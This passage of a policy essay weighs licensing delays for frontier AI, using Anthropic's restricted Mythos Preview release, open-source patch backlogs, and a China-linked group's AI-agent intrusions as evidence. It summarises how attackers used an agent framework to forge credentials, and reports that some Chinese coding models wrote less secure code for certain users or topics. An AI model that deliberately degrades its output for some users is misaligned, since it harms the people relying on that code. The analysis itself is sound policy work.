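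Toner has some sympathy for people who want to hold back open releases by a year or two, but she rejects trying to withhold them indefinitely. A terrorist needs a certain level of ability, not the best model in the world, and that level keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land. At present lags, one country's licence could not delay open releases by even a year or two unless foreign developers depended heavily on the models it withheld.

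She acknowledges that her argument has limits. The buffer may be too short if several threats arrive together or if vital systems are very hard to fix. Her argument also covers only misuse. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of controlling machines more capable than people.

### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the best available test of the argument, although no law required it. From April 2026 about 50 organisations had access through Project Glasswing. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first. In June the company added about 150 more, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In August it began scanning business customers'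 code with the successor model, Mythos 5. These customers receive the model's output but cannot use the model directly, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). Ding and Anderson report that Mythos Preview was still not on general sale in November.

Companies with their own engineers made quick use of the head start. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that most partners each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The update doesn't report how many of the 10,000 or more serious flaws the partners found had been fixed, so Firefox is the clearest success.

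Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did much worse. Anthropic scanned it with its models and reported flaws to the maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals for May, which Anthropic (2026) has since updated.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
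| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, maintainers patched about 100 reported flaws a month, while Anthropic reported more than 600. At that patching rate, the remaining flaws would take nearly four years to fix, and the whole backlog would have been unpatched when the first comparable open-weight model appeared.

These figures probably overstate the danger. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be mistaken, and it may have missed fixes that maintainers didn't announce. But a patch protects nobody until users install it, and the figures don't show how many have. They also cover flaws found by all of Anthropic's models, so they don't measure what Mythos Preview alone contributed.

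Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic had released too little detail for anyone to check its claims. Anthropic's public ledger partly addresses the second complaint. It lists a code derived from the details of each finding, so once those details are published, anyone can check that they match what Anthropic recorded earlier. Until then, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is real.

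VulnCheck, a security company, has tracked the programme since April. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 entries marked as fixed in the ledger, a narrower count than the 629 patches on Anthropic's dashboard. VulnCheck also linked 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them, which it takes as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That inference is weak, because the result would be the same if the programme had got flaws fixed before attackers noticed them. Its evidence on quality is stronger. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and rated only six as real flaws, all of low severity.

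Extra people would have helped these volunteers more than extra months of secrecy. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Companies fixing their own code had no such difficulty. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, but The Next Web describes it as credits. Credits may pay for more scanning and draft patches, but maintainers still have to review the findings and patches.

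The head start was also shorter than Anthropic had expected. On 2 June it predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within six to 12 months. Less than four months later, its researchers cited GLM-5.3 as such a model, though it may not have fully matched Mythos Preview. Defenders would be wiser to plan for the shorter end of such a range.

### Attacks that didn't need the newest model

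CrowdStrike, a Glasswing partner that sells security services, reported in October on a hacking group that it calls Vapor Panda and links to China. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) summarises the findings. For 11 days from 17 October, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries using ARTEX, a program that lets a language model plan and carry out intrusions. The targets included foreign ministries and telecommunications companies, as well as American defence and semiconductor companies. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers got into nine organisations. ARTEX ran mostly on a DeepSeek model, with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

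The hackers relied on familiar techniques. At a Greek government body, the operator gave the AI agent a 2022 copy of a mail server's directory, containing keys that the organisation had probably never changed. The agent used them to forge an administrator's credentials and read people's mail. Changing the keys would have prevented this, unlike Glasswing's search for unknown flaws. It is also CrowdStrike's first recommendation, according to National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*. Organisations could have done this years earlier, without any warning about AI.

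AI made the attacks faster and let one operator pursue many targets at once. Microsoft found that another China-linked group that used ARTEX sometimes gained privileged access to a victim's cloud systems within three hours of first targeting it. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a human stayed in control of Vapor Panda's attacks, and that Google's researchers have seen no evidence of hacking without a person involved.

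The evidence doesn't establish that open weights were to blame for these attacks. Neither article says whether the group ran DeepSeek's model on its own machines or used a hosted service, where the provider could have closed the account. According to iTnews, ARTEX's documentation suggests the program can also connect to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. ARTEX itself has spread much as published weights do. Its developer withdrew the code in October because of misuse, but copies still circulate.

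An American licence for the newest models would not have stopped Vapor Panda, which relied on abilities that were already available. Delay can protect people only from abilities that attackers don't yet have. Organisations need better defences against the abilities attackers already have, whether or not the next model is delayed.

### What the delay costs

A licence that delays diffusion most immediately harms people who would have used the model for good purposes. Bernardi and colleagues point out that blocking an AI system's knowledge of viruses might hinder bioterrorists but also students and scientists fighting disease. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations by June, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced security tools. A licence that denied everyone access would be worse for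 these defenders than Anthropic's restricted release.

American developers could also lose users under a licence, particularly one that covered open weights. Chinese models made up 41% of open-model downloads on Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*. Chinese developers' share of use on OpenRouter rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to more than 45% by April 2026.

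These figures don't show what a licence would do, because Chinese developers gained their lead while the United States had no licence for open weights. The Manhattan Institute attributes that lead mainly to low prices and to irregular American releases, which make it hard for customers to plan ahead. Chinese companies also offer more generous terms, with 81% of their releases above 20 billion parameters carrying one of two very permissive licences, compared with 29% of American ones. Downloads are also a poor measure of commercial success, as Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* acknowledges. But the figures do show that people who couldn't get an American open-weight model would have popular alternatives. It is less certain that customers of closed models would switch, since nobody has shown that many left Anthropic for Chinese models in June.

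Users who switched might get weaker safeguards, as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek suggested. Open weights don't make that inevitable, because in the same tests OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. A subtler risk is insecure code. CrowdStrike found in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws if the request mentioned subjects sensitive in China, such as Tibet. The consultancy Booz Allen found that three of four Chinese coding models wrote less secure code when told that the user worked for the US government. The Manhattan Institute, which wants American models to replace Chinese ones, concedes that there is no public evidence that the Chinese state has planted a hidden flaw.

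Just Security argues that restricting American open releases would send governments, universities and start-ups around the world to Chinese models without slowing China down. This is a strong objection to a long ban on American open weights, but a weaker one to a review lasting a few weeks, because an organisation choosing a model to build on for years can usually wait a few weeks for it.

Enforcement adds its own burden. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* notes that nuclear non-proliferation took an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Even then, it was only partly enforceable, and only because nuclear weapons need enriched uranium. A policy of permanently denying access needs measures like these. A licence intended to gain six months would not, but officials who refused to give up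 when the six months ended might be drawn towards them.

### Designs that waste less of the delay

Suppose each month of real delay is worth v to defenders, and each month of holding back a model costs everyone else k. A hold of R months against a lag of L months delays the capability by only min(R, L) months, so its net value is

v × min(R, L) − k × R

If the monthly value of delay, v, is smaller than the monthly cost of a hold, k, no hold is worthwhile. If v is larger, the best hold lasts exactly as long as the lag before followers catch up, because every month after that costs k and gains nothing. For example, if v is 3, k is 1 and the lag is six months, a six-month hold has a net value of 12, a 12-month hold has a net value of 6, and an 18-month hold has a net value of zero. A longer hold remains useful if followers need the released model to catch up.

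Several designs try to end the hold at the right time, or to make each month of it more useful.

| Design | What ends the hold | What it assumes about the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Moving threshold | An open model catches up | It can be any length, if testers can tell when it has closed |
| Time-limited review | A fixed deadline | It is longer than the review |
| Staged access | Defenders are ready, or safeguards are strong enough | It is long enough to find, fix and install patches |
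| Safe harbour | A published schedule of open releases | It is long enough for an older American model to beat new Chinese ones |

Bernardi and colleagues suggest that controls on relative performance may stay feasible for longer than controls on a fixed level of ability. A legislature could therefore require a licence only for models that outperform the best open-weight model by a set margin. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on CAISI's scale and Opus 4.6 scored 999, so a margin of 100 points would have put the threshold at 900, and Opus 4.6 would have needed a licence. Once an open model scored 900, the threshold would rise to 1,000 and Opus 4.6 would no longer need one. Officials would not have to predict how long open models would take to catch up or decide to lift the restriction.

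The test would have to measure the dangerous ability directly, on private tasks, so that inflated public scores didn't raise the threshold too early. A foreign developer could free American companies from the rule by publishing a strong model, but by then the rule would offer little protection. This reasoning doesn't apply to accidents inside a developer, because a rival's open model doesn't reduce that risk.

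The authority could have a fixed period for review, after which the developer may release the model unless officials have found a specific danger. Security researchers already set a similar limit, usually giving software makers 90 days before publishing a flaw. If open models lag by four months, a 90-day review would end before an equivalent appeared. If the lag fell to two months, the last month of review would be wasted because an equivalent would already be available. Anthropic reported in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so 90 days would help a well-staffed software maker considerably but leave most of the open-source backlog unpatched. A deadline also protects developers from an authority that never answers, but a short-staffed authority might let dangerous models through.

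A licence could stage access, letting a developer supply selected defenders immediately and the public later. This raises v, because defenders can use the withheld model to find flaws, and lowers k, because fewer useful applications have to wait. The June directive instead led Anthropic to cut off the defenders along with everyone else for 14 days. Staged access still requires someone to choose the defenders, and the first choices favoured large companies. Giving customers the model's findings without direct access, as Anthropic did in August, should let many more of them benefit with less risk of misuse.

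The Manhattan Institute proposes that any company claiming an antitrust safe harbour should have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each has passed an independent risk evaluation. American AI companies have asked Congress for this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats, including distillation, without the risk of breaking antitrust law. The institute admits that the range of models strong enough to beat Chinese ones yet safe enough to publish is narrow.

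If Chinese open models trail the best American models by six months, an American company that waited a year to publish its models would be releasing models about six months behind the Chinese ones. To win users, it would have to publish within six months, which would release the weights sooner than otherwise and give defenders less time to prepare. Cooperation against distillation might offset some of this by lengthening the lag. The company could also leave hacking material out of the published version's training, as Tencent and Moonshot may have done. That would give ordinary users a competitive American model without giving attackers the newest hacking capabilities, but security teams that wanted to run a model on their own machines might still prefer a Chinese one.
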